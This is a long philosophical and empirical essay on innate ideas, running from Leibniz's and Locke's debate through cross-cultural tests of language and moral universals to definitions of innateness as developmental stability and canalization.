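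Leibniz compared innate principles to the missing premise in an enthymeme, which is an argument with an unstated premise. "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal" leaves out that all men are mortal, and a person can reason this way without thinking of that premise. In the same way, Leibniz held, everyone uses the principle that nothing can both be and not be. He said that people, however uncivilised, get upset when a liar contradicts himself about something they care about.

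This is his best answer to the example of children, since it replaces assent with behaviour as the evidence. A child who has never heard the maxim may still object to a contradiction. Leibniz compared general principles to the muscles and tendons we use in walking, and observed that we walk in accordance with the laws of mechanics without thinking about them, but this does not show that we know mechanics. A child might likewise reason in accordance with the principle without having it in mind in any form, and Locke could say that the child simply sees that these two statements conflict. Leibniz replied that the force of the inference must lie partly in the unstated premise. That may be true of what makes the inference valid, but it does not settle how the child reasons.

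### Veins in the marble

Leibniz argued that innate principles are dispositions, not thoughts, and explained this by comparing two blocks of marble. One is uniform, so a sculptor could carve it into Hercules as easily as anything else. The other has veins that mark out the shape of Hercules. The sculptor must still work to uncover and polish the veins of this block, but Hercules is "in a way innate in it".

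The uniform block stands for a bare faculty, the possibility of coming to know something, and the veined block for what Leibniz called "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation" towards particular truths. He could therefore say, against Locke, that people still have to learn innate truths. The senses prompt us to look for them and a teacher may help, but we find them in ourselves.

Bennett doubts that Leibniz had a clear concept of such dispositions. He finds the comparison suspicious because there is nothing dispositional about a vein, which is a structure that exists whether or not anyone carves the stone. This is a fair criticism of the image, but it also suggests that a nativist needs to explain what about the mind's structure disposes it towards one truth and not another. Leibniz did propose that unnoticed mental activity always accompanies our dispositions, though he had no way to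 check this.

In *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet* (1648), a reply to his former supporter Henricus Regius, Descartes compares innate ideas to an inherited tendency to gout. The comparison shows that a disposition can be real long before it has any visible effect. But we know about the tendency to gout because some families get it more than others who live in much the same way. Nativists say that every human being has the disposition to form an idea such as that of God, so they have no unaffected family to compare and lack the kind of evidence that makes hereditary gout believable.

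In the same work, Descartes claimed that all ideas are innate. *Leibniz and the Cartesian Epistemology* quotes his reason, that external objects only give the mind an occasion to form ideas "by means of an innate faculty". Innateness would then no longer distinguish some ideas from others. Leibniz similarly believed that all our thoughts come from the soul's own depths, but he set this aside when arguing with Locke and granted that some ideas come through the senses.

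### Is the claim still trivial?

Locke argued that nativism is either false or trivial, and appealing to dispositions seems to risk making it trivial. In *Leibniz on Innate Ideas and Kant on the Origin of the Categories*, Vanzo defines a concept as dispositionally innate if we have had a disposition since birth to think thoughts involving it in appropriate circumstances. If "appropriate circumstances" can include any experience, every concept anyone acquires counts as innate. Leibniz's defence is that the mind is, in a phrase Vanzo takes from Nicholas Jolley, "differentially predisposed" towards some ideas and not others.

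Bennett tries to make this more exact. To have the capacity to know some truth P is for a conditional of this form to hold:

If Q happens, I will become aware of knowing P.

Whether the capacity to learn something can count as already knowing it depends on Q. Bennett knows that the San Andreas fault lies where two tectonic plates meet, so he must always have had the capacity to learn it, but he could learn it only through suitable experience. For other truths, Q might be just growing up, or sitting and thinking in the right way, and then it is reasonable to say that the knowledge was there all along.

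This would answer Locke, but Bennett sees that it can't be Leibniz's whole answer, since Leibniz allowed that the senses and teachers often play a part in Q. The nativist then has to separate experience that prompts an idea from experience that supplies it. Vanzo, following Stephen Stich, does this with a notion of innateness on which sensory stimuli may prompt the idea but its content comes from the mind.

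One way to distinguish an innate disposition from a general capacity to learn is to vary the experience and see whether the result varies with it. If many different experiences lead people to the same principle, the mind is behaving like Leibniz's veined block of marble, whereas if people believe whatever they are taught, it is behaving like the uniform block. So dispositional nativism can avoid being trivial, but only if nativists say which experiences count as prompts and which principle should result.

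Shared experience could also explain some of Leibniz's own examples of innate ideas. He said that we have the ideas of being, unity and substance because we are beings, unities and substances, and can find these ideas by reflecting on ourselves. He described us as "innate to ourselves". But Locke counted reflection as a kind of experience. Everyone has a self to reflect on, just as everyone has seen the sun, so everyone could have learned these ideas through reflection.

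### What would count against a disposition?

Leibniz answered Locke's objections without saying what would prove him wrong. Locke had said that innate maxims should be clearest in children and uneducated people. Leibniz replied that we notice such maxims only by attending to them, and that these people are mostly occupied with their bodily needs. He added that although custom has spoiled their minds less, they have also gained less from teaching. When Locke asked whether education and custom could blot out innate principles, Leibniz answered that they could only obscure them. He even granted that whole peoples had never thought of God. He added that some languages have no word for "being", but nobody doubts that their speakers know what it is to be.

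Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave little that could count as evidence against the claim that a principle is innate. A person who does not show the principle may lack the disposition, may never have met the right prompt, or may not have paid attention. Leibniz expects educated adults to show more innate knowledge than children, but Locke would expect the same if the knowledge were learned.

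If innate principles can stay hidden, the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 whether or not everyone shows the principle, so either finding is weaker evidence. Suppose an innate principle stays hidden so often that the probability of everyone showing it is only 0.2, compared with 0.05 for a learned principle. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the principle is innate, and then finds people who do not show it, should fall only to about 0.46. With the earlier figure of 0.95 in place of 0.2, they would have fallen to 0.05. Finding the principle in everyone would raise the probability to 0.8, compared with 0.95 under the earlier figure.

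Leibniz could keep his view that every human mind contains the same principles, but only by making their presence harder to observe. His claim was about what people would find in themselves under the right conditions, and a survey records only what they say and do. He made one checkable prediction, that people accept the two great maxims as soon as they hear them. A test would have to leave out people who had not understood the words, and it would need a measure of understanding other than assent. Otherwise anyone who disagreed would be excluded as not having understood. Even if the prediction held, it would not show that the principles are innate, since Locke explained quick assent by self-evidence.

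### Innate need not mean true

Later in the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant raised the separate problem of why the world should conform to an innate principle. His main target was Christian August Crusius, who held that God had planted certain concepts in our minds. Kant's example was the concept of a cause, which includes the thought that the effect must follow. He argued that if God had merely built us to connect events in this way, we could say only that we are unable to think of them otherwise, not that the effect is necessarily connected with its cause.

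Adding that God would not deceive us does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply is hard to defend against the charge of circularity and assumes that we know God's plans. One critic asked how we know that experience is not meant to clear away our innate ideas, as a farmer burns off wild growth before planting. Kant added that we have no reliable way to tell which principles God implanted and which only seem innate.

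Vanzo argues that none of this rules out innate concepts. Kant denied having a theory of innate concepts, but on Vanzo's reading his account was very close to Leibniz's: we are born with capacities that lead us to form concepts such as cause and substance once experience begins. Kant thought these concepts fit the world because they help to structure our experience, so whatever we experience must conform to them. They therefore tell us about things as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves.

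Leibniz is less exposed to the objection than Crusius, since he did not usually argue that a principle is true because it is innate. He wanted proofs wherever possible, even of axioms. But he thought the most basic truths could not be proved, and Bennett asks why a lie could not be written on the soul as easily as a truth. The difficulty is greatest for the instincts, because Leibniz called natural feeling the perception of an innate truth but had no proof of that truth until someone had explained the instinct. A feeling could be inborn in every human being and still be a poor guide to what is right.

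## Cross-cultural surveys: how universality is tested in people

Locke and Leibniz had only travellers' reports as evidence when they argued about universal consent. Linguists and anthropologists now have detailed descriptions of hundreds of languages and societies. To use them to test whether a trait is universal, a researcher has to define the trait, choose a sample, decide how many exceptions to allow, and work out how many of the societies with the trait count as independent evidence.

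The definition of "language" can by itself determine whether a property is universal. "All languages have vowels" is false if sign languages count as languages, as linguists now accept they do. The linguist Joseph Greenberg, whose work in the 1960s founded the modern comparison of languages, excluded any property that something must have to be called a language. Such properties are universal only because of what the word "language" means.

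### Absolute and statistical universals

An absolute universal has no exceptions, while a statistical universal is a tendency that holds in most cases. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) reprints some of Greenberg's universals, including one of each kind. He claimed that all languages normally put the "if" clause of a conditional statement before the conclusion, and that the subject "almost always" comes before the object in ordinary statements. Either kind of universal can also be conditional, in the form "if a language has X, it has (or tends to have) Y".

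A survey can refute an absolute universal by finding one exception, but it cannot establish one. In *The myth of language universals*, Evans and Levinson (2009) estimate that people have spoken at least half a million languages. About 7,000 survive, and fewer than a tenth of those are well described. Suppose one language in a thousand lacks some feature. A sample of 500 unrelated languages would then include no exceptions about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and a sample of 30, the number Greenberg used, would include none 97% of the time. The linguist Matthew Dryer concluded that strong tendencies are more worth studying than supposedly exceptionless rules.

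An exceptional language is stronger evidence against innateness than an exceptional person, such as a baby born with nine toes. If a language lacks a feature, generations of normal children have learned to speak without it, so the feature can't be an innate requirement of language. People might still have an innate preference for it.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. Francis Galton objected that cultures may be alike because they share an ancestor or have borrowed from each other. Tylor's 350 cultures were therefore not 350 independent cases. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

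Suppose ten societies live on two islands, five on each, and all ten have a rule that a host must feed a guest before asking his name. Suppose also that, without any universal tendency, a society has a 50% chance of adopting such a rule. If each society had decided independently, the probability that all ten would adopt the rule by chance would be 1 in 1,024, and the agreement would be strong evidence that something about people favours it. But if a single people settled each island and their descendants kept the founders' customs, the rule was adopted only twice, and the probability is 1 in 4. If one group of founders copied the rule from the other, the probability is 1 in 2.

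Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. For n societies in equal groups of m, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With n = 10 and m = 5, the ten societies are worth two independent cases if r is 1, and about 3.3 if r is 0.5.

One remedy is to sample societies that are far apart and not closely related. To do this, the anthropologist George Peter Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of similar cultures. The resulting standard sample has 186 societies, but even these resemble their neighbours. By one crude rule, they count as only 58 to 107 independent cases, depending on the trait.

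The other remedy is to keep the related societies but count changes instead of societies. If people often drop rules about guests, the fact that none of the ten societies did is informative, even though they inherited the rule. If several languages in one family have changed their word order, each change is a new case, however closely related the languages are. Counting changes requires a family tree, which linguists can build by comparing basic vocabulary.

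### Greenberg's universals under attack

Greenberg first looked for features that all languages share, but gave up because of what he called the "meagreness and relative triteness" of the results, and turned to conditional universals. A well-known one is that languages with the normal order subject–object–verb have postpositions far more often than chance would predict. Postpositions are words like "in" and "on" that come after the noun ("the canoe in") instead of before it, as in English ("in the canoe").

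Evans and Levinson gave counterexamples to every item on a published list of supposedly universal language features. Cognitive scientists had come to believe that linguists had found a rich set of such absolute universals. But Chinese and Malay do not mark tense on the verb. Kayardild, an Australian language, has no auxiliary verbs, and Riau Indonesian uses neither fixed word order nor case endings to distinguish subject from object. Greenberg had proposed that all languages form the negative by adding something to the sentence, but classical Tamil does it by leaving out the tense marker.

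Their other complaint was that some universals are impossible to refute. On one view, the innate Universal Grammar that Chomsky proposed is a toolkit from which each language takes what it needs. A language that lacks a feature is then not a counterexample, and linguists can add any unexpected feature they find to the toolkit. Linguists can also protect a rule by reanalysing the exceptions. One proposed rule says, roughly, that "him" in "John saw him" cannot mean John. In Old English the equivalent pronoun could mean John, but a defender of the rule can say that Old English had two pronouns that sounded the same.

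Chomsky held that a linguist could infer that a principle is universal from one language, rather than from a survey of many, if a child could not learn that language without the principle and children are equally able to learn any other language. He inferred universality from innateness, so exceptions count against his conclusion but do not show which step of the argument is wrong.

### Universals beneath the surface

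The journal printed replies alongside the attack. In one, the linguist Mark Baker argued that languages can differ on the surface and still share a more abstract structure. His example was the rule that a verb combines with its object before it combines with its subject. In English the verb and object form a unit ("ate the meat"). Mohawk word order shows no such unit, but Mohawk speakers can build the object into the verb and say the equivalent of "the baby meat-ate". They cannot build in the subject and say "baby-ate the meat". Irish puts the subject between the verb and object, but the verb and object are adjacent when the clause has no tense. Baker thought the rule held for well over 90% of known linguistic diversity, and he knew of no counterexample that had survived investigation by linguists open to abstract analysis.

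Evans and Levinson objected to that last condition. In their response, *With diversity in mind* (2009), they defended analyses that stay close to the surface, arguing that these distort the data less. Baker had an answer to the charge that his rule is unfalsifiable. He noted that linguists had seriously considered whether some languages, such as Dyirbal in Australia, combine the verb with the subject first, and had rejected the idea after looking at more languages. Still, the rule shows up as word order in one language and compound verbs in another, so its universality depends on the linguist's judgement that these are the same thing.

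The psychologist Iris Berent made the more basic point in her reply that universals of languages are not the same as universals of minds. All speakers might share a preference that other pressures, such as history or the limits of the mouth and ear, often override. She tested this with syllables that do not occur in English. Languages favour syllables that begin with a rise in sonority (roughly, the loudness of a consonant), like "bnif", over ones that begin with a fall, like "lbif". English speakers tend to mishear "lbif" as "lebif". They make this kind of mistake less with "bdif", where sonority stays level, and least with "bnif". Korean speakers show a similar pattern, although Korean arguably has no syllables that begin with consonant clusters.

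Berent's experiments are better evidence about minds than any count of languages, because the speakers had no experience with the clusters tested. But the speakers did have years of experience with other speech sounds, and Berent accepts that her results do not settle whether the preference is universal or innate.

### Word order on the family tree

Dunn, Greenhill and colleagues (2011), in *Evolved structure of language shows lineage-specific trends in word-order universals*, applied the method of counting changes to Greenberg's word-order claims. They studied eight features, such as whether the verb precedes the object and whether the adjective precedes the noun, in four language families (Austronesian, Indo-European, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan). For each pair of features, they fitted two models to each family tree. In the first model, each feature changes at rates that don't depend on the other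 feature. In the second, the rates for one feature depend on the state of the other, so a language might switch to postpositions more readily once its verbs come last. If the second model fits better, the features have evolved together.

According to one generative theory, a child sets a single innate switch that puts verbs before objects and prepositions before nouns, so these features should always occur together. Greenberg's followers expected them to usually occur together in every language family. Dunn and colleagues studied four families and found that few pairs of features were strongly linked, and that most links held only in particular families. For example, the order of numeral and noun was linked to the order of adjective and noun in Austronesian, but not in the other three families. They concluded that cultural evolution is the main influence on word order.

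This is good evidence against the single switch but weaker evidence against a general tendency, because a link cannot show up in a family where few languages have changed, even if it exists. Four of the eight features never vary in Bantu, which leaves only 6 of the 28 possible pairs to test there. *Greenbergian universals, diachrony, and statistical analyses* (2011), a reply published in *Linguistic Typology* the same year, disputed the finding. Jäger and Wahle later developed a way to pool the evidence from all families, including languages with no known relatives, in *Phylogenetic Typology* (2021).

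### The test of 191 universals

The largest test so far also pools the evidence. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) checked 191 conditional universals from the linguistic literature against Grambank, a database of the grammar of 2,430 languages. Two of the team, Simon Greenhill and Russell Gray, also worked on the 2011 paper.

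They first ignored Galton's problem and tested only whether the two features in each universal tended to occur together. Of the 191 universals, 174 (91%) passed. They then repeated the analysis, controlling for resemblance between related and neighbouring languages, and the number fell to 89 (47%). So nearly half of the apparent successes depended on counting related or neighbouring languages as independent.

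For these 89 they compared models of dependent and independent change, as Dunn and colleagues had, but on a family tree of the world's languages. Sixty universals (31%) passed both tests. How well a universal did depended a great deal on its type:

| Type of universal | Example | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a rarer feature implies a commoner one | A language with a special form for two things also has a plural | 24 of 30 (80%) |
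| Narrow word order: one word order implies another | Object before verb implies postpositions | 24 of 65 (37%) |
| Broad word order: word order goes with some other part of grammar | Verb-first order goes with certain ways of marking subjects | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Other | If possessed nouns agree with their possessors, verbs agree with subjects | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Even the hierarchical universals are tendencies. Evans and Levinson cite Nen, a language whose basic verb stems refer to two things. Its speakers add the same ending to the stem for "one" and for "three or more".

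The 60 universals are evidence against the view that word-order links are merely specific to particular families. Verkerk and colleagues found that the predicted combinations are concentrated in some families but have also evolved repeatedly in separate families and regions. However, some links are stronger than others, and their strength may differ between families, so the 2011 result could be partly right.

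The correction for ancestry is uncertain because it relies on a tree of the world's languages whose deepest branches are hard to establish. When Verkerk and colleagues controlled only for known language families, 67 of the 89 universals still held. *Computational Typology* (2025), a review of such methods, warns that controlling for ancestry does not fully remove non-independence.

### Why languages might agree without innate grammar

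Verkerk and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish between the possible causes with their analysis. Several of these possible causes require no innate ideas or principles of grammar.

Speakers everywhere face the same problems of communication, such as showing who did what to whom, which they can do with word order, case endings or agreement on the verb. Evans and Levinson also appeal to communication to explain why nearly all languages add a word or ending for "not". People make fewer negative statements than positive ones, so it is efficient to mark the negative ones, and a listener might miss a negative shown only by an omission. Listeners may also find sentences easier to follow when the main word of each phrase comes in a consistent position. This could depend on innate limits of memory or attention, but an empiricist can accept those, since they are not knowledge of grammar.

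Some links may be by-products of how languages change. Words meaning "for" often develop from verbs meaning "give". If the verb comes before its object, the new word also comes before its noun, so the language gains a preposition even if its speakers have no preference for prepositions.

A shared environment explains similarities in vocabulary better than it explains similarities in grammar. Most or all languages have words for relatives, body parts, and the sun and moon, but everyone has had the chance to learn about these, as Locke said of the ideas of fire and the sun.

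The statistical corrections are meant to remove the effects of diffusion and common descent. These effects matter particularly for word order. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* reports that the linguist Johanna Nichols thought word order follows geography more than ancestry. Correcting for descent is impossible for a feature that every language has. If all languages come from one ancestor and none has ever lost the feature, there are no changes to count, and the effective sample size is one.

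### Seven moral rules in 60 societies

Locke claimed that almost every moral rule is condemned by some whole society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested their theory's opposing prediction that people everywhere consider seven kinds of behaviour morally good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting others' property. They chose these seven because game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, identifies each as a solution to a problem of cooperation.

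The study used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, designed to reduce Galton's problem. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of description, including work by an ethnographer who had lived there for over a year and knew the language. A search of this archive for passages on ethics and norms returned 3,460 paragraphs, and two of its authors judged whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For dividing resources it was only 0.14, because the third coder had also counted ordinary sharing. The coders discussed their differences until they agreed.

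Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, for whom stealing openly could be admirable as a show of dominance. However, seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk valued respect for property. Curry and colleagues concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". David Hume had held that people esteem the same virtues in all nations and ages.

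The result of 961 out of 962 means that ethnographers almost never reported people condemning these behaviours, but it does not establish that every society approves of them. There was evidence of approval for property in 90% of the societies, for helping family in 78%, and for dividing resources in only 15%. Of the 420 combinations of seven behaviours and 60 societies, 156 have no evidence either way. Curry and colleagues reasonably attribute many of these gaps to thin records, since they found more of the seven values in societies whose records had more paragraphs, but the gaps still cannot be counted as agreement.

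The method also made approval easier to find than disapproval. Just mentioning "property rights" or "family loyalty" was enough for a positive score. The independent coder could not have found a counterexample in the other 2,034 paragraphs, because two authors had already set them aside.

A bigger limitation is that the survey defined the rules broadly. It counted not stealing as respect for property even if the rule applied only within one's own group. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed considerably over who could own what, including whether people could own each other, and that narrower categories would have been less common. Locke's examples were narrow, and the Greeks and Romans who left unwanted infants to die could also have praised loyalty to family. So the survey is good evidence against Locke's sweeping claim, but it doesn't rule out his examples of disagreement over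 particular rules.

The theory can also absorb exceptions, because it allows that people may condemn a form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory, given that some utilitarians deny any special duty to family and anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such cases in the 60 societies and found none, so these views are outliers. That is a fair answer for the claim about whole societies, but it means that individuals do not all assent, and Locke and his opponents were arguing about individual assent.

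### The machine-read extension

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies with a computer program that searches the ethnographic texts for words from a dictionary for each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. They considered the method valid because its results agreed well enough with the earlier hand-coding.

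This makes it less likely that the first result came from the coders' judgement or an unlucky choice of 60 societies. But it isn't an independent replication, because the texts come from the same archive and reflect the same ethnographers' decisions about what to write down. Adding societies also brings back some of Galton's problem, because the original 60 were chosen to be relatively unrelated.

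Both surveys also looked only for values the theory had already named. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether ready-made frameworks capture the moral concerns of non-Western societies, and starts from traditional lists of acts said to bring divine punishment. Bloom pointed out that people everywhere seem to moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection to cooperation. If he is right, the seven rules are at most part of what human moralities have in common.

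### Why societies might share moral rules

Even if all seven values are universal, Curry and colleagues' own theory gives a reason they might not be innate. People in every society have relatives, live in groups and quarrel over things, so they face the same problems of cooperation. They could work out similar solutions, or learn them from their parents, and groups that never found any might not last. Locke explained the praise of promise-keeping in much the same way. Curry and colleagues describe morality as a mixture of biological and cultural solutions, and Bloom noted that they do not say which parts are innate.

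In their reply, they also assumed that some of the machinery is innate, and predicted that moral values would therefore be moderately heritable and depend on distinct brain structures. The first prediction is a poor test because heritability does not measure innateness.

A shared environment can also make a practice universal. Infants in every society are helpless for years, so any society that survives has had to care for kin, and children grow up seeing it done. Some rules could have been passed down from a time before human groups dispersed around the world. Others could have spread from one society to another, as tobacco smoking did. The sources that Curry and colleagues used had an average publication date of 1961, by which time missionaries, traders and colonial governments had reached most of the societies described. Some of the respect for property that ethnographers recorded may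 have arrived with them.

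## Developmental stability: when a universal trait counts as innate

Even if a survey finds a trait in every society, the trait may not be innate, because every society gives its children many of the same experiences. One way around this problem is to ask how the trait develops and whether it would still appear if people grew up in different surroundings. Several philosophers have tried to define innateness as this kind of developmental stability.

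### Innate diseases and innate beliefs

Stich (2011), in *The Idea of Innateness* (first published in 1975), took up Descartes's comparison of innate ideas to hereditary gout and asked what makes a disease innate. The symptoms need not be present at birth. Stich proposed that a person has a disease innately if, from the beginning of life, it is true that they would in the normal course of events have the symptoms on reaching a certain age. He included "from the beginning of life" to rule out infections caught in childhood whose symptoms appear at puberty. He added "in the normal course of events" because a disease can be cured before its symptoms appear. A child cured at five of an innate disease whose symptoms appear at ten still had it for five years, although the symptoms were never going to appear.

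Under this definition, a person has a belief innately if it has been true from the beginning of their life that they would hold it at the appropriate age in the normal course of events. This answers Locke's objection about children, because a belief can be innate in a child who does not yet hold it.

But too many beliefs meet the condition. In the normal course of events, children come to believe that night follows day, that things fall when dropped, and that drinking water quenches thirst. These beliefs are universal, but people learn them. Stich considered counting abnormal upbringings too, such as a childhood without light, gravity or water. But for almost any belief, some physically possible upbringing would prevent it, so if all such upbringings count, hardly any belief is innate.

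"Normal" is also vague. Stich imagined a person who falls ill because a chemical builds up in the body. If the chemical occurs naturally in the local drinking water, it is unclear whether the person has an innate disease or is just susceptible to the chemical. If the chemical is nitrogen from the air, the illness looks much more like an innate disease, even though the person's body is the same in both cases.

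The bacteria in our intestines are André Ariew's counterexample to treating every universal trait as innate. Nearly everyone has them, but we get them from food and water after birth. Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, quote his explanation that a trait can be universal either because its development is insensitive to the surroundings or because it depends on something always present in them. Ariew counts a trait as innate only if its development is insensitive. Universality is a sign of such development, but a constant environment can also produce universal traits.

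### Plotting a trait against its environment

To show how sensitive a trait is to the environment, biologists raise organisms with the same genotype, or genetic makeup, in different environments and plot the trait against the environment. The graph is called the genotype's norm of reaction. In some turtle species, for example, eggs develop into males below about 30°C and into females above it, so the graph of sex against temperature is a step. In birds, incubation temperature makes no difference to sex, so the graph is flat.

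Comparing two genotypes gives two lines. If both slope upwards and stay parallel, the environment changes the trait in every individual but leaves the difference between the genotypes the same. If the lines cross, the genotype that grows taller in one environment grows shorter in the other, so neither can be called the taller one without naming the environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that real norms of reaction are unlikely to be parallel.

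The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested in 1998 that a flat norm of reaction might be all that anyone can salvage from the old concept of innateness. If P(G, E) is the trait that genotype G produces in environment E, then a trait T is innate for G when

P(G, E) = T for every environment E in a stated range.

Developmental stability is a stronger condition than universality, because a survey covers only the environments in which people live. Everyone surveyed has grown up with water, so the survey cannot show whether people would form the same beliefs about thirst without it. Frank Keil's finding that children grasp kinship terms at about the same age is more informative, because the children were learning different kinship systems.

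*Innateness and Canalization* (Ariew, 1996) makes two objections to defining innateness this way. First, a norm of reaction shows only the effect of conditions that stay fixed throughout development. Animals may grow to the same size at a steady 15°C and a steady 25°C but not if the temperature keeps changing. Second, the norm is an average over many individuals, while innateness concerns how one individual develops. The first objection is more serious, because Sober could answer the second by requiring the trait to appear in each individual and not just on average.

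### Canalization

Ariew's alternative came from the developmental biologist C. H. Waddington, who observed that embryos reliably form the same organs despite disturbances. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. If a knock pushes the ball up the side of a deep valley, it rolls back and still ends up in the same place. He called this stability canalization. Ariew proposed that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalized against differences in the environment, both at the start of development and during it. A trait that temperature changes could disrupt is therefore less innate than one that would develop the same way despite them.

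Ariew thought that canalization also explains why a norm of reaction is flat, meaning why a trait turns out the same across a range of environments. Stefan Linquist disagrees, arguing that Waddington's landscape only redescribes this stability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Biologists treat canalization as something to explain, perhaps by genes that can compensate for one another or by feedback that corrects errors.

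Mallon and Weinberg think that Ariew identified the problem of universal learned traits but did not solve it. The belief that water is wet is also insensitive to many differences in upbringing. To find a child without it, one would have to imagine a child who drinks only orange juice and never encounters water. Including such a case hardly helps if innateness is a matter of degree. If 999 of 1,000 possible environments contain water, the belief develops in 99.9% of them and would count as almost perfectly innate, even though people learn it in much the same way as they learn bus routes.

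Giving more weight to unusual environments creates the opposite problem, because then having ten fingers is not innate either. Thalidomide, a drug that some women took during pregnancy, disrupts the growth of a baby's limbs. Mallon and Weinberg see no principled way to include the orange juice and leave out the thalidomide, especially since the thalidomide cases really happened.

Mameli and Bateson, in *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), consider a stricter definition, which counts a trait as innate only if a mechanism evolved to keep its development on course. This definition does better with beliefs about water, since we probably did not evolve a mechanism to protect them. But it excludes inherited diseases, which no mechanism evolved to protect, and it may include some learned abilities. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that people's ability to classify plants and animals is both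 well protected and learned from their culture.

### Three kinds of songbird

Ariew illustrated degrees of innateness by ranking the songs of three kinds of songbird that Sober had described. In this ranking, song is most innate in birds that sing their species' song even if they grow up in silence. It is less innate in birds that need to hear a song first, though any species' song will do. It is least innate in birds that sing their species' song only after sessions of call and response with a tutor of their own species.

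Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery objected in 2008 that this ranking works only because it considers a single environmental factor, the songs a young bird hears, when real birds are sensitive to many. A male brown-headed cowbird's song depends relatively little on the songs of other males, while a song sparrow's depends on them heavily, so by this measure the cowbird's song is more innate. But courtship with females influences the male cowbird's song much more than it influences the songs of most sparrows, so the ranking reverses when courtship is the factor considered.

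A trait has a separate degree of canalization for each factor in the environment. One trait is clearly more canalized than another only if it is less sensitive to every factor. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much weight each factor gets. The factors can also interact, so a trait's sensitivity to one may depend on another. Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate?*, mentions canaries that develop normal song after months of tutoring, but also develop it without tutoring if they have enough testosterone at adolescence.

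Griffiths and Machery added that the factors that affect a trait's development are often surprising. For example, male rats whose mothers licked them less as pups perform worse sexually as adults. A trait may therefore look canalized only because nobody has varied the right factor. This is a serious problem for any claim that a human trait is stable, because researchers can't deliberately vary most of a child's environment.

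Khalidi replies that licking gives a pup no information about how to mate, so it should not affect whether we judge the ability innate. He defines an innate capacity as one that can develop from experience containing much less information than the capacity itself. His reply is reasonable under that definition, but it doesn't help Ariew's, under which a trait is less innate the more it depends on the environment in any way.

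### Who chooses the range of environments

All these definitions depend on a range of environments. Sober thought there might be one correct range, but he found it hard to avoid the conclusion that researchers pick whichever range suits their purposes. If so, two researchers could disagree about whether a trait is innate even if they agree on how it develops.

Mameli and Bateson tried several ways of making the choice less arbitrary. One is to count an environment as normal if it is common enough. If most members of the species must share it, the warm and cool nests of turtles cannot both be normal. Lowering the threshold to 10% does not help, because fewer than one bee in ten gets the diet that turns a larva into a queen, and that diet is normal for bees. Using frequency also makes innateness depend on current habits. If everyone took the antidepressant Prozac, a Prozac-free diet would be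 abnormal, and the euphoria Prozac caused would count as innate.

Another way is to count only the environments to which a species is adapted. Humans did not evolve with thalidomide in the womb or in the weak gravity of Mars, which would alter our bones, so neither prevents normal limbs from counting as innate. But the belief that water is a liquid then counts as innate too, because humans evolved with water, and a child could be kept from learning this only in an environment that is abnormal for our species.

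Khalidi objects to restricting the range to normal environments, because some of the best evidence for innateness comes from abnormal ones, as when an animal raised alone still behaves like others of its species. A normal range is especially unhelpful for testing whether universal human traits are innate, because every environment in it includes the experiences that all people share.

The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill proposes that scientists should always say which environments they mean. This makes claims of innateness checkable, though it doesn't settle which range of environments is correct. Fixing the range before looking at the results also helps, because otherwise a researcher can keep adjusting it until the traits that already seemed innate count as innate.

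### Not acquired by a psychological process

Richard Samuels, a philosopher of cognitive science, took a different approach called psychological primitivism. On his view, a feature of the mind is innate if psychological theories must include it to explain other things, but no psychological theory could, even in principle, explain how we acquired it. A theory from neurobiology or another science might still explain how we did. The belief that water quenches thirst is not innate, no matter how many people hold it, because we learn it by drinking, and learning is a psychological process.

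Samuels defined innate features as those with no psychological explanation. But some changes to the mind fit this definition and are clearly not innate. Phineas Gage acquired new personality traits when an iron rod injured his brain, and Jerry Fodor imagined a pill that gives people a knowledge of Latin by changing their brain chemistry. To exclude such cases, Samuels added that an innate feature must also arise in normal development, but this brings back the problem of saying what is normal. He also had to restrict his definition to the mind, because a turtle's sex would otherwise count as innate. It has no psychological explanation and arises in normal development, yet it depends on the temperature of the nest.

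Primitivism also requires a clear boundary between psychological and other processes. Some birds need to hear song, but it doesn't have to be their own species' song. Fodor holds that this kind of triggering is not a psychological process, while many biologists who study behaviour think it is. For a primitivist, this classification determines whether the song is innate, although Mameli and Bateson consider the choice of label unimportant.

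Mallon and Weinberg keep the requirement of stability but add a condition about the process that produces the trait. They define an innate trait as one that develops across the normal range of environments through a closed process, which tends to produce the same outcome, or one of very few, whatever the environment. The belief about thirst is stable, but it is not innate, because it comes from general learning, an open process that can produce many different beliefs when people's experiences differ.

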